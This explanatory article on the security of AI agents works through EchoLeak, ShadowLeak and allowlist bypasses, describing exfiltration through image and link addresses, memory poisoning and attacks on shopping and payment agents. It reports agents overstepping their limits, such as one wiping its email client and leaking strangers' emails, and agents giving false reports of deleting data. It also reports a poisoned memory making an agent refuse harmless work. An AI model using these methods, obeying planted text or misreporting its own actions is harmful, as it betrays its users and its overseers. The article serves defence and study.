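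Some of the errors in the first two columns are debatable. One user tells her agent to "make or update tasks" when a colleague asks, and the colleague later asks it to make a task high priority. The test counts it as a mistake if the agent does this without asking, although many people would call a change of priority an update. Of the 300 conversations, 82 involve a neighbouring action of similar risk, which the instructions for generating them describe as the most ambiguous boundary. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge more generally that their tests assume a right answer where reasonable people may disagree.

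Other studies confirm that agents go beyond their instructions even without an attacker. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) collected 44 real cases and built a test around 14 kinds of pressure that might lead an agent to exceed its authority. Only two of the 14 were malicious. *DelegationBench* (2026) cites an evaluation of four models in which agents acted without authorisation in 10.5% to 26.6% of runs, and did so more often under ordinary pressure than under prompt injection.

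The user can prevent some of this by being specific. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested agents that manage software systems and found that they acted on the wrong target mainly because the request did not name one. Vagueness about the purpose did less harm as long as only one target was possible. For example, "archive the newsletters from last month" is safer than "clear my inbox", though the user has to know in advance what the inbox contains.

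### The impossibility argument

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that no fixed policy can stop every attack of this sort without blocking some honest requests. In outline:

1. Whether an action is appropriate sometimes depends on a fact that the agent cannot check before it must decide.
2. A dishonest sender can write the same email that an honest sender would write.
3. The agent can base its decision only on what it observes.
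4. The agent is therefore equally likely to act on the honest email and on the dishonest one.
5. Any change that makes it less likely to carry out the attack makes it more likely, by the same amount, to refuse the honest request.

Let *p* be the probability that the agent acts when it sees a certain email, given everything else it knows. The agent makes a mistake with probability *p* if the email is a lie and 1 − *p* if it is true. These probabilities add up to 1, so at least one of them is a half or more. An agent that follows a strict rule, with *p* at 0 or 1, is certain to be wrong in one of the two situations.

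The proof is valid, and it also applies to a human assistant who must act on the same email and cannot check it. How often premise 1 holds is an open question. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian write that their theorem does not establish that such pairs of situations exist in every deployment. Whether they do depends on what the agent can verify and what the attacker controls. They expect such ambiguity to become more common as agents work with less supervision, but their experiments don't measure how common it is.

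### Checking the claim, asking the user, or holding back

If the agent can check the decisive fact through a channel the attacker doesn't control, the two situations no longer look the same and the argument doesn't apply. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge this, and mention cryptographic proof of a sender's identity and comparison with outside records. The agent could check the refund in the company's approval system, and the forged quotation by searching the sent folder.

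However, each check covers only some claims. Verifying that the email came from the landlord's office does not show that the user agreed to anything on the phone. A prediction, such as that an impatient client will leave, may have no record to check it against. The informal argument still holds for such claims, because an attacker who knows which facts the agent can check will lie about something else.

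The user often knows facts that the records don't contain. She knows whether she spoke to the landlord on Monday, so asking her "Did you agree to send him your bank statements?" would settle the matter. Asking takes some of her time but removes the dilemma, which is why Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian limit their conclusion to fully autonomous agents. However, the agent has to ask about the doubtful fact itself. If its request for approval repeats the attacker's story as fact, as Claude Code's did with the forged maintainer comment, she has little reason to object.

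Agents do not reliably ask for clarification. *AM-Bench* (2026) found that they seldom did so when a task's constraints were unclear. How often they ask also depends on the software around the model, or harness. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, the same small OpenAI model asked a question in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's own harness and in 10.5% in another. The evaluation cited in *DelegationBench* found that agents that asked first exceeded their authority less often.

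When an agent asks for missing information, it can also give an attacker a new opportunity to insert instructions. *ASPI* (Sehwag, Shan and colleagues, 2026) adapted 728 attack scenarios from AgentDojo, the set of simulated workplaces that Choi and colleagues also used. In one version, the agent had a complete request and met the attacker's instruction in data from a tool. In the other, the agent had to ask for a necessary detail, and the instruction arrived with the answer. When the agent had to ask, the attack success rate rose from 1.8% to 34.0% for OpenAI's o3 and from 2.2% to 35.7% for Gemini 3 Flash. Claude Opus 4.7 stayed near zero in both versions, so the weakness is not inevitable.

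These attacks used planted instructions rather than false claims, and they worked only because the attacker's text got into the user's answer. In *When AI Agents Ask, Attackers Can Answer* (2026), Siegel of Scale AI, the company behind the test, explains that this could happen through a document the user consults or a system that passes messages between her and the agent. For example, if the agent asks where to send the statements and she pastes in a paragraph from the landlord's email, his words reach the agent as part of her reply. He has no such route if she types "no, I never agreed to that" directly into the agent's own app.

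The remaining option is to accept a less useful agent, which is consistent with the impossibility argument. An agent that never sends bank statements in response to an email will never fall for this lie, but it will also delay every honest landlord. Whether that is a good trade depends on how common lies are and how much each mistake costs, which the theorem does not cover. Suppose one such email in 100 is fraudulent, a fraudster with the statements would cost the user 2,000 pounds, and a delay to an honest request would cost her 5 pounds. Always sending the statements would then lose her an average of 20 pounds per email, and never sending them would lose her about 5 pounds. For a request to confirm a meeting, where a lie might cost her 10 pounds, the same calculation favours replying.

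OpenAI compares an agent to a customer-service worker who can grant refunds. Customers sometimes falsely tell the worker that a refund never arrived. Businesses have long expected some of these lies to succeed, so they limit how much the worker can pay out.

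## Email, files and memory: how an agent leaks or destroys what it was given

An attacker who gets an agent to act on his text still gains no data unless the agent can reach something private and pass it to him. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, set out three conditions that together make such a theft possible. Simon Willison is a programmer and blogger who helped coin the term "prompt injection". His conditions are:

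- the agent has access to private data
- it reads untrusted content
- it can communicate with the outside in a way that could carry the data off

Willison calls the combination the lethal trifecta. If any one of the three is missing, the theft fails.

| Agent | Private data | Untrusted content | Way out | Can an outsider steal data through it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the user's mailbox and sends mail | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
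| Compares kettles on the web, with no login, saved details or memory | No | Yes | Yes | No, because there is nothing to take |
| Works only on notes that the user wrote herself, and can send mail | Yes | No | Yes | No, because his text never reaches the agent |
| Summarises the mailbox as plain text and cannot contact any other system | Yes | Yes | No | No, though he may get a false summary in front of the user |

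A mail account meets all three conditions by itself. The inbox holds private messages, anyone can write to it, and the agent can send data out by email. In Willison's example, someone sends an email asking the assistant to forward the user's password-reset messages to a stranger and then delete them.

A way for data to leave is the easiest condition to overlook. A web address can contain any text, and requesting the address sends that text to the server. If an agent's answer includes a picture stored on the attacker's server, with stolen data in the picture's address, the user's app will request that address to display the picture. The attacker can then read the data in the server's log. An agent can leak a bank balance this way even if it has no tool for sending email.

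A developer can look for the combination in its own product, but a user who connects tools from several makers may create it without noticing. Willison mentions a GitHub connector that met all three conditions. It could read bug reports from strangers, open the user's private code, and publish changes where the strangers could see them.

Willison wrote in 2025 that an attacker could "easily" trick such an agent. This is outdated for plain orders, which GPT-5.2 almost always resisted in tests by Choi and colleagues, but forged facts worked far better on the same model. The trifecta concerns what an attacker can take once he has tricked the agent, whatever method he used. It covers only theft. An attacker who wants the user's files deleted doesn't need to receive any data, so preventing the agent from sending data out does not stop him.

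### EchoLeak

In early 2025, Aim Labs, the research team of the security company Aim Security, demonstrated EchoLeak, a complete data-theft attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot answers an employee's questions by searching her mail, files and chats. Only employees can use it, but anyone can email an employee. The public catalogue of software flaws lists EchoLeak as CVE-2025-32711.

Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, describes how it worked:

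1. The attacker sends an email that looks like guidance for staff.
2. The employee later asks Copilot about something the email covers. Copilot finds the email in her mailbox and adds it to the context, along with her own documents.
3. The planted text leads the model to pick out the most sensitive item in the context and write it into the address of an image in its answer.
4. Her browser requests the image, and the attacker's server receives the address with the secret inside.

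"Zero-click" means that the victim doesn't have to click anything. SecurityWeek's *'EchoLeak' AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* explains that she doesn't even have to open the email, but she does have to ask Copilot about a related subject. Aim Labs therefore wrote one long email covering many workplace topics, such as onboarding and leave of absence, so that a wide range of questions would lead Copilot to retrieve it.

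Aim Labs found a way past each of Microsoft's safeguards. A filter for prompt injections let the email through because the email was worded as advice to the employee and never mentioned an AI system. Copilot removed outside links from its answers but did not recognise every way of writing one. The browser loaded images only from approved addresses, but one of these belonged to a Microsoft service that would fetch outside pages on request, and that service passed the secret along. The email also included an instruction not to refer to it, so Copilot's answer did not name it as a source.

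The attack could leak anything in Copilot's context, including the chat history and any documents Copilot had retrieved, but not everything the employee could open. Ravia's conclusion that it completely compromised "data integrity" is too strong, because the demonstration copied data without altering it.

According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025 and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May. Both disclosed the flaw on 11 June, and customers did not have to do anything. In the catalogue entry reproduced by GCVE (2025), Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Both judged that the attacker needed no account and that the loss of confidentiality was high. Microsoft gave the higher score because it also counted some effect on integrity and treated the damage as spreading beyond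 the faulty component.

No one has reported a victim. Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA entered "none" under exploitation three days after the disclosure. Microsoft runs the service and can search its own records, so its statement is better evidence than a public web search that found no victims, although Microsoft was reporting on its own product.

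Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known use of prompt injection as a weapon to take data from an AI system in live use. "Weapon" overstates it, since EchoLeak was a demonstration by researchers. On the day of the disclosure, Willison (2025) described it as an extended variant of an attack already seen in a dozen products. Ravia makes the narrower and more plausible claim that EchoLeak avoided the restrictions of earlier demonstrations, in which either the user had to point the assistant at the malicious page or the attacker could take only certain data.

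ShadowLeak, a similar attack from the same summer, would have been harder for a victim to trace. It targeted users who had connected Gmail to ChatGPT's Deep Research, an agent that reads many sources and writes a report. A crafted email with invisible instructions led the agent to find sensitive messages and visit a web address that contained them. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the request came from the agent's servers, so the user's browser and her employer's monitoring might show no trace of it. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. This case also has no publicly known victims.

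### When an approved address leaks

Developers usually respond to such reports by blocking the route by which data leaves, commonly with a list of approved addresses. Willison's running collection of cases, *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*, shows how often these lists have allowed something their makers had not considered.

Salesforce, which sells customer-management software, had left an expired web domain on its list of allowed sites. Researchers registered the domain and received customer data there, in a case Willison described in September 2025. Anthropic's Claude Cowork, an agent for office tasks, could contact only certain sites, but one was Anthropic's own service for developers. In January 2026 the security firm PromptArmor showed that planted text could make the agent upload the user's files to an attacker's account on that service. In May, Willison described a flaw in Microsoft's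 Copilot Cowork. The agent could email its user without asking, presumably because a message to the user's own inbox seemed harmless. Such a message could contain an image from an outside site, and opening the message sent data to the attacker.

Anthropic had a stricter rule for ordinary Claude chat. The tool that opens web pages accepted only addresses that the user had typed, that had come up in a search, or that were linked from a page it had already opened, so the model could not build an address out of private data. The researcher Ayush Paul got around this rule by building a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet and a pretext for spelling out the user's name. The tool accepted each link, but the order in which the model followed them spelled out the private data. He obtained the user's name, home city and employer, which Claude had remembered from earlier conversations. By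 the time Willison wrote about the attack in July 2026, Anthropic had stopped the tool from following links on pages it had opened.

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which reached personal accounts in June 2026, restricts outgoing requests more broadly. OpenAI says planted instructions can still affect ChatGPT's answers in this mode, and its head of security said the mode isn't meant for everyone because it makes the product less useful. Willison infers that the default settings do not reliably prevent this kind of theft.

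### Agents of Chaos

EchoLeak took months of specialist work on one company's product. In February 2026, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues used a much simpler method in *Agents of Chaos*. They let twenty AI researchers talk to agents on a live system for two weeks and try to make them misbehave.

The agents ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to chat, files and a long-term memory. Four (Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn) used Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The other two, Doug and Mira, used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own virtual machine, an email account, access to the chat service Discord, and a shell, a text interface for running any command on the machine. The agents could also edit the files that held their own instructions. Each had an owner, the study's word for the user it served, and the other researchers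 approached it as strangers.

**The email client.** A researcher asked the agent Ash to keep a fictional password secret from Ash's owner. Ash agreed, but then mentioned in public that a secret existed, so she asked it to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting email. She kept pressing, and Ash eventually offered to reset the whole email account, which it called the "nuclear" option. She approved, and did so again when Ash asked her to confirm. Ash then wiped its email software and reported that the secret was gone.

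The owner had to reinstall the email client by hand. When he checked the mailbox on the provider's website, the email the stranger had asked to have deleted was still there, because Ash had removed only its local access to the account. Asking her to change the password would have been better for everyone.

**Requests from strangers.** Another researcher complained to Ash about a lost email, accused it of a privacy breach and said time was short. He then asked for a table of all recent messages so he could find his own. Ash sent him the senders and subjects of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him, and later the full text of nine unrelated ones. Doug and Mira, the Claude agents, also did most of what a stranger asked, such as listing, moving and transferring files, although these tasks didn't benefit their owner.

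In a related test, the researchers planted made-up personal details in the mailbox that Jarvis managed. Jarvis refused when a researcher asked directly for the owner's social security number. When the same researcher asked for the whole email that contained the number, Jarvis sent it, including the social security number, bank account and medical details. In terms of contextual integrity, Jarvis refused a request that named a sensitive type of information but did not check whether the recipient was entitled to that information.

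**Impersonating the owner.** A researcher changed his display name on Discord to that of Ash's owner. In the channel where they had been talking, Ash checked his account number, which doesn't change with the name, and refused him. He then opened a new private channel, where Ash had no record of the earlier conversation, and it accepted him as the owner. On his instructions it deleted the files that held its memory, character and tool settings, and gave him administrative access. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's permanent account number into the agent's standing instructions. That would help on Discord, but an agent also deals with people through services that have no such number.

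Ash's claim to have deleted the secret was one of several false reports. In another exchange, a researcher objected that Ash had named him in a public post. Ash said more than a dozen times that it would stop responding, but it answered whenever someone new addressed it. It also told him that it had erased the record of his name. It had removed the name from its memory files, but the name remained in the context of the current session. A user who relies on such reports may stop looking for a problem that still exists, as Ash's owner might have done if he had not checked the website.

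A stranger could also do damage without deceiving the agents. One researcher sent more than ten emails with attachments of about 10 megabytes each, and the mail server stopped working after the tenth. In a different test, when asked to monitor a file, Ash started two programs that would have run forever, and it reported the job as complete.

Shapira and colleagues describe several of the many attacks that failed. One agent decoded a disguised message, recognised it as an attempt to collect data from other agents, and refused to pass it on. It also rejected instructions hidden in a picture and more than 14 variants of fake system commands. Ash refused to send an email with a forged sender address, even after the researcher explained that it was a harmless exercise. Jarvis, which had already disclosed the private emails, refused to alter them on the server.

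Doug and Mira both rejected an email from someone who claimed to be their real owner and said that an impostor had taken over his Discord account. They were right to refuse, but they confirmed their judgement by asking the Discord account whether their owner still controlled it. If the warning had been true, the impostor would also have said yes, and the check would have misled them.

The failed attempts mostly looked like attacks, with disguised code, false system messages or an open request to forge something. The successful ones looked more like requests for everyday favours, such as finding a lost email or keeping a secret. This fits Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's view that ordinary requests with a false premise will be the harder problem.

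However, the study does not show how often either kind of attack works. Shapira and colleagues set out to find weaknesses and did not try to estimate failure rates. They did not record every failed attempt, and several researchers had tried to impersonate the owner before one succeeded. Most of the worst outcomes involved the Kimi agents, but the researchers did not give both models the same tests, so the study does not compare them fairly.

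The set-up was also riskier than OpenClaw's makers recommend. They advise that an agent should serve one user and that untrusted people should not have direct access to its chat channels. Shapira and colleagues ignored this advice and removed the default limits on tools. A user who followed the advice would have been safe from the impostor on Discord, but strangers could still use her email address to send large attachments or ask for favours.

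### Memory poisoning

In most of these cases the harm came during or soon after the conversation that caused it. An agent with a long-term memory can also carry an attacker's text into tasks that he knows nothing about. This is memory poisoning, and it works in stages:

1. The agent reads a message from the attacker, perhaps while clearing the inbox.
2. It saves part of the message as a note, for example that the user's accountant has a new address.
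3. The harness later adds the note to the context for another task. By then the original message may no longer be there, and the note looks like something the user once told the agent.
4. The model acts on it.

OpenClaw, for example, keeps its memory in ordinary text files. The harness loads several of them, including the agent's instructions, into the context at every turn, and the agent can rewrite all of them. A sentence that gets into one of these files can therefore have about the same authority as the developer's instructions.

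In *Taming OpenClaw*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) planted an invented policy rule in an OpenClaw agent's long-term memory. In later sessions, the agent cited the rule to refuse a harmless request from its user. This is one illustrative case, so it gives little evidence of how often an attacker would succeed.

In *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher persuaded the agent Ash to help him write a "constitution" for its Discord server. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory, but the document itself stayed on a website where the researcher could change the rules whenever he liked, without touching Ash's memory again. He added "holidays" on which agents were supposed to behave in particular ways, then asked Ash to read the constitution and follow it.

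Ash refused about half the time. After each refusal the researcher reworded the document, sometimes using the reasons Ash had given, and Ash eventually complied with every instruction. On a supposed security test day, Ash tried to get another agent to shut down by sending it six manipulative emails. It also removed people from the server because the document listed them as banned. Ash shared the link to the document with other agents unprompted, which gave the researcher a possible way to reach them too.

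The refusal rate of about a half comes from one person's dealings with one agent, so it is not an estimate for memory poisoning in general. The researcher also had to remind Ash to consult the document. An attacker who had only sent an email could not give that reminder and would have to wait for the user to give the agent a task that brought up the note.

Ash's memory kept the wrong things. The link to the constitution lasted from one session to the next, but Ash's suspicion of the man who had used its owner's name did not carry over to the next channel. Mira's memory had a similar gap. After Doug warned it about a researcher who kept asking for files, Mira said it would refuse her in future, but Shapira and colleagues found no lasting record of this in its memory files.

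A user who suspects that her agent has stored something false should therefore read the stored notes herself, because the agent's account of its own memory may be wrong. Deleting a bad note may not be enough. A running session can still contain information that was deleted from the files, as Ash's exchange with the researcher it had named shows, so she should also start a new session. If the note is a link, she should check the page's current content, which its author can still change later.

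## Purchases and payments

If an agent can make payments, an attacker can profit more simply by getting it to pay him than by stealing data such as the user's emails or card number. He only needs the agent to choose his shop, add his item to the basket, or accept that it owes him a fee.

### From search to delivery

The kettle purchase has six stages, and outsiders can interfere with every one.

| Stage | What the agent relies on | What a hostile party can do |
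|---|---|---|
| Search | Search results and the pages behind them | Fill a fake shop's page with keywords so that it ranks above real shops |
| Comparison | Descriptions, reviews, ratings and pictures | Plant instructions in a review, or a false promotion in a picture |
| Selection | Its own ranking and the buttons on the page | Get an unsuitable kettle ranked first, or forge a button so that the agent clicks "Buy Now" |
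| Checkout | The basket, discount codes and the delivery address | Add an item, raise the quantity or collect the user's details |
| Payment | The payee and the amount due | Invent a fee |
| Delivery | Order pages and messages about the parcel | Get the agent to cancel the order or pay a false delivery charge, or simply never send the kettle |

Besides sellers and reviewers, sites that have no part in the sale can interfere with a purchase if the agent visits them. Unit 42 describes a hypothetical case in which an agent looks for a discount on a coupon site, and hidden text there leads it to add a gift card for the attacker to the basket. The team wrote this case with the help of language models.

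*Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026) studies a seller who alters his product picture so that an agent working from screenshots buys the product even though it costs more than the user's price limit. The seller develops the alterations on open models he can inspect, then uses them against a model he can't inspect. He also needs to know how the page will look on the agent's screen, which a real seller may not know, so the paper presents the attack as a controlled test, not as a claim about live shops.

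### How often shopping agents gave way

In *Who Pays the Price?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 264 attacks on a working imitation of an online shop. In the indirect attacks, the attacker could write only what an ordinary reviewer or seller can, such as reviews, ratings and product details. In the direct attacks, the attacker could change the user's request. A real seller can rarely do that, so the direct attacks serve mainly as a comparison.

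The researchers tested two browser agents, Nanobrowser and Browser Use, each with OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They ran every attack three times on each of the four agent-model combinations, for 3,168 runs in all. GPT-5 also judged whether the attacks had succeeded, and it agreed with human annotators about 91% of the time.

| Agent and model | Indirect attacks that succeeded | Indirect attacks that disrupted the user's task | Direct attacks that succeeded |
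|---|---|---|---|
| Nanobrowser, GPT-5 | 41.67% | 22.86% | 79.01% |
| Nanobrowser, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68.59% | 36.97% | 85.80% |
| Browser Use, GPT-5 | 52.99% | 19.23% | 92.28% |
| Browser Use, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53.85% | 45.30% | 76.85% |

Replacing GPT-5 with Gemini raised the success rate of indirect attacks by 27 points in Nanobrowser and by less than one point in Browser Use. A model's behavior in one agent is therefore a poor predictor of its behavior in another.

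Wang and colleagues also sorted the indirect attacks by who would suffer from them.

| Party harmed | Examples | Success against Nanobrowser | Success against Browser Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Unwanted purchases, altered orders, disclosure of personal or payment details | 49.54% | 50.46% |
| Seller | Biased reviews, false ratings, malicious cancellations, inflated orders | 59.95% | 56.71% |
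| Platform | Fake platform notices, unauthorised actions, skipped steps, endless loops | 48.21% | 46.13% |

Most runs in the platform row also appear in other rows. The researchers labelled every indirect attack on a user or seller as also harming the platform in some way, so their finding that attacks almost always harm the platform as a by-product follows partly from their definitions.

Attacks on sellers succeeded most often. They disrupted the user's task in more than a third of runs, compared with fewer than a fifth for attacks on users. Unwanted purchases, in particular, had a high success rate and caused little disruption. A user who asked for a kettle would still get one, but it would be the kettle the attacker chose, so checking whether the agent had finished the task would not reveal the attack.

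The attacks succeeded most often when the attacker's goal was close to the user's request. Attempts to promote a product in the category the user was shopping for succeeded in 70.83% of runs against Browser Use and 79.17% against Nanobrowser. For products from another category, the success rate fell to about 30% against either agent. Instructions to do something other than buy succeeded in 5.56% of runs against Browser Use and 27.78% against Nanobrowser.

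This may help explain why planted instructions worked so much better here than in Choi and colleagues' tests of GPT-5.2, where such instructions almost always failed. An instruction to buy a different kettle is closer to the task than an instruction to send money to a stranger. But GPT-5.2 is also newer and faced older attacks, so the comparison can't show how much the resemblance matters.

Some attacks failed only because the agent got lost before it reached the planted text. In a test of attacks meant to cause unwanted purchases, the attacker succeeded in 70.8% of runs when Browser Use started from the shop's home page, and in 97.2% when it started at the planted text. Wang and colleagues conclude that their rates are a lower bound on the threat to a more capable agent, because it would reach the text more often. This follows only if the more capable agent is no better at refusing to do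 what the text says.

The researchers also tested whether agents would notice when a hostile review, written to make them cancel an order, contradicted its own star rating. With the mismatched rating, the attack's success rate fell from 55.56% to 19.44% against GPT-5 but stayed at 86.11% against Gemini. Noticing such a mismatch gives little protection in practice, because the attacker also chooses the rating and can make it match the text.

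Altered pictures also changed what the agents chose. Wang and colleagues offered them three packs of Diet Pepsi and added a false promotion to the picture of the least popular one, a pack of 15, without changing the text or price. The agents went from choosing that pack 10% of the time to choosing it 76.67% of the time. When the researchers also gave it a low rating, the share was 23.33%, still more than double the original. The trial was small and covered one product, but it shows that a filter for planted text would miss manipulation through pictures.

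The study did not test any added defences, and both models date from 2025. It shows that ordinary reviewers and sellers can have a large effect on some shopping agents. Every run contained an attack, so the results don't measure how often users will meet one.

### Live sites that asked agents to pay

Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes attacks that the security company found on the public web. One site offered documentation for a fake Python library, a package of ready-made code. The attacker had filled the page with keywords so that an agent searching for help with a coding error might find it.

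The page contained a false claim that the error came from a missing licence, which a developer could buy for 3 dollars. It appeared in a hidden passage and in the page's structured data, a machine-readable summary that site owners provide for search engines. Zscaler suggests that some agents may give structured data more weight than ordinary text. A buyer could pay by card, through a link to the payment company Stripe, or by sending about 0.0012 ether, a cryptocurrency. Anyone who sent the ether received a fake licence key, so the agent would have had reason to think the problem was solved. Zscaler linked the same GitHub account to ten such projects.

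Zscaler tested whether agents would pay by building one that could browse and make payments, then running it with 26 models in a sealed test environment with no real money. Four models paid: Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.2 90B Vision, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The agent had no spending limit, and its instructions let it choose which tools to use. Zscaler chose these settings to measure the greatest possible exposure, so a product with a spending limit or a confirmation step might do better.

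The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but they were larger than the 0.0012 ether the site requested. Zscaler thinks the attacker may have used the same wallet for earlier attacks, so these payments are not evidence that an agent fell for this one. Even a payment of exactly 0.0012 ether could have come from a person, because the page showed human visitors the same demand. The wallet also doesn't prove that nobody paid, since card payments would not appear in it.

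OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in an AI incident monitor, lists financial losses among the results. An AI system wrote the entry's summary, and Zscaler's findings do not support it. Zscaler also overstates its sandbox results by calling them "measurable real-world impact".

A second site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and included hidden instructions for AI systems to treat it as the official address. None of the 26 models accepted it as official when Zscaler also gave them the real site. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when it was presented with other web sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it was the only source. A shopping agent that finds an unfamiliar kettle shop is in a situation closer to the last two, because there may be no genuine version of the shop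 to compare it with.

### Why small payments get through

A spending limit usually only compares the amount of a payment with a maximum. If a user lets her agent spend up to 40 pounds without asking, a 3-dollar charge for a licence fee passes even if she doesn't owe the fee.

Amit Banker, who directs security research at Zscaler, told the security news site SC Media that the attackers may have deliberately chosen sums of 1 to 5 dollars. Such payments are too small to set off most fraud alerts or worry the user, and they fit within the limits people typically give their agents. Zscaler's test had no spending limit, so it could not confirm his suspicion, but the suspicion is plausible because small payments add up. If 10,000 agents each paid 3 dollars, the attacker would collect 30,000 dollars, and no single user would have much reason to complain.

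A cap on total spending would stop one agent from paying many such fees, but the first few would still go through. Restricting who may receive the money works better here. An agent allowed to pay only for a kettle, and only to a shop the user has approved, could not buy a software licence at any price. Something other than the model has to enforce that restriction, because the attacker has deceived the model.

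### How AP2 authorises a purchase

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, lets shops and payment companies check what a user has authorised before they accept an agent's order. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that preventing prompt injection is infeasible and requires developers to treat every agent as a potential attacker.

The central record is a mandate, a digitally signed statement of what the agent may do. Only the holder of a secret key can sign it, and any later change to the statement invalidates the signature. The current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, has two types. The shop checks the Checkout Mandate, which covers what the agent may buy. The payment companies check the Payment Mandate, which covers how much the agent may pay, to whom and by what means.

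If the user is present, the kettle purchase goes like this:

1. The agent fills a basket, and the shop returns a signed list of the items and the total.
2. The agent drafts both mandates and passes them to a "trusted surface", a screen that runs on ordinary code with no language model.
3. The screen shows the user what she is about to approve. She confirms, for example with a fingerprint, and the software signs the mandates.
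4. The credential provider, which may be her digital wallet, checks the Payment Mandate and releases a payment token for this purchase.
5. The shop compares the Checkout Mandate with the basket it signed. Its payment processor checks the token, and both return signed receipts.

Each mandate contains a hash, a short code computed from the contents of the shop's signed list. If someone swaps the basket after the user approves it, the new basket's hash won't match the one in the mandate and the purchase fails.

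The user can also authorise a purchase in advance and leave. She signs "open" mandates, which set conditions such as a maximum price. When the agent finds a suitable kettle, it fills in "closed" mandates for that exact purchase and signs them with its own key. The shop and the payment companies receive both sets of mandates and check that the purchase meets her conditions. If they are unsure, they can ask her to come back and confirm.

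The company that provides the agent sometimes signs the mandate instead of the user. Under one option in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the company shows the user the mandate on its own screen and signs with its own key. The shop then has to trust the company to have obtained the user's consent and to have kept the key out of the agent's reach.

Version 0.1 of AP2 focused on card payments with the user present, according to the roadmap in the protocol's earlier documentation. Google has since given AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards, whose working groups are continuing the specification. Lumar, which sells website analysis software, dates the donation to April 2026. As of 28 July, Lumar classed AP2 as in early pilots, with large partner lists but no verified use by an outside company in a live product.

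### What a signed limit of 40 pounds stops

Suppose the user signs an open mandate for a kettle and goes to work. The table compares a mandate that sets only a price limit with one that also lists approved shops and acceptable kettles. AP2 supports all three conditions.

| What happens | Price limit only | Price limit, approved shops and acceptable kettles |
|---|---|---|
| A shop tries to charge 55 pounds | Refused | Refused |
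| A thief copies the open mandate and tries to spend with it | Refused, because he lacks the agent's key | Refused |
| Hidden text adds a 5-pound gift card to a 30-pound kettle | Accepted | Refused, because the basket contains an extra item |
| A fraudulent shop takes 35 pounds and sends nothing | Accepted | Refused, unless the shop is on the list |
| An honest shop charges 39 pounds for a kettle that costs 25 elsewhere | Accepted | Accepted, if shop and kettle are on the lists |

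The limit blocks the 55-pound charge, as intended, but the fraudulent shop's charge goes through because the user agreed to spend that amount. The shop's signature on the basket proves that nobody altered the offer in transit, but a fraudster can sign a false offer. AP2's security guidance acknowledges that an injection may still lead an agent to a malicious product. It relies on the mandate's conditions to limit the loss, which in this example is 35 pounds rather than everything in the user's account.

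A list of approved shops would have saved the 35 pounds, but a user who wants the cheapest kettle on the web can't name every shop in advance. The agent also drafts the mandate, so if a fake shop has already deceived it, that shop may be on the list it gives her to sign. The trusted surface would show her the shop's name. That is more informative than the vague click request that Claude in Chrome displayed before the forged "Buy Now" attack, but she couldn't tell from the name whether the shop was honest.

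A deceived agent could even spend more than 40 pounds by using the same open mandate to buy two 35-pound kettles at once. AP2 forbids this and makes the ordinary code around the agent's model responsible for preventing it. Payment companies may reject the second purchase, but the rules do not require them to. Whether the limit holds therefore depends partly on how well the agent's developer has built that code.

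A spending limit can be recorded in the wrong units. AP2's documentation defines the maximum as a whole number of cents, but the example beneath the definition uses 100.50, which looks like dollars. A later example uses 20000 to mean 200 dollars. A developer who confused the two conventions could turn a limit of 40 pounds into 40 pence or 4,000 pounds. Mao and colleagues warn of this type of mistake, in which an agent makes the right decision but a unit conversion produces the wrong payment.

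### Attacks on an AP2 shopping agent

Debi, Zhu and Gupta (2026), in *Whispers of Wealth*, built a shopping system that followed AP2's earlier design, which had three mandates instead of two, and ran it on Gemini 2.5 Flash. When they asked it for outdoor basketball shoes, it recommended sensible products in ten runs without an attack. They then added an instruction to one product's description, and the system ranked that product first in all ten runs.

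In six of the ten cases, the ranking clearly contradicted the shopper's request, such as one for a particular brand. In the other four, the product partly fitted the request, so the instruction may not have been the only reason for its position. The signatures remained valid because the attack took effect before there was anything to sign. Version 0.2 would not change this, since the agent still chooses the product before it drafts a mandate.

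However, the experiment measured rankings, not completed purchases. The tested design required the shopper to approve the basket, so she might have noticed the wrong brand. She would have been less likely to notice that a plausible shoe came from a bad seller.

In another test, the attacker was a user of the system who tried to get other people's data. He succeeded in two of ten runs, for instance by claiming to be someone else, and the system began to retrieve data in three more. This happened because a language model decided whose details to fetch. Version 0.2 requires ordinary code to carry out such checks, so a system that followed it properly should refuse him. The experiment shows that a valid signature is no evidence of a good choice, though the percentages are rough because each test had only ten runs on one model.

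### Card tokens and x402

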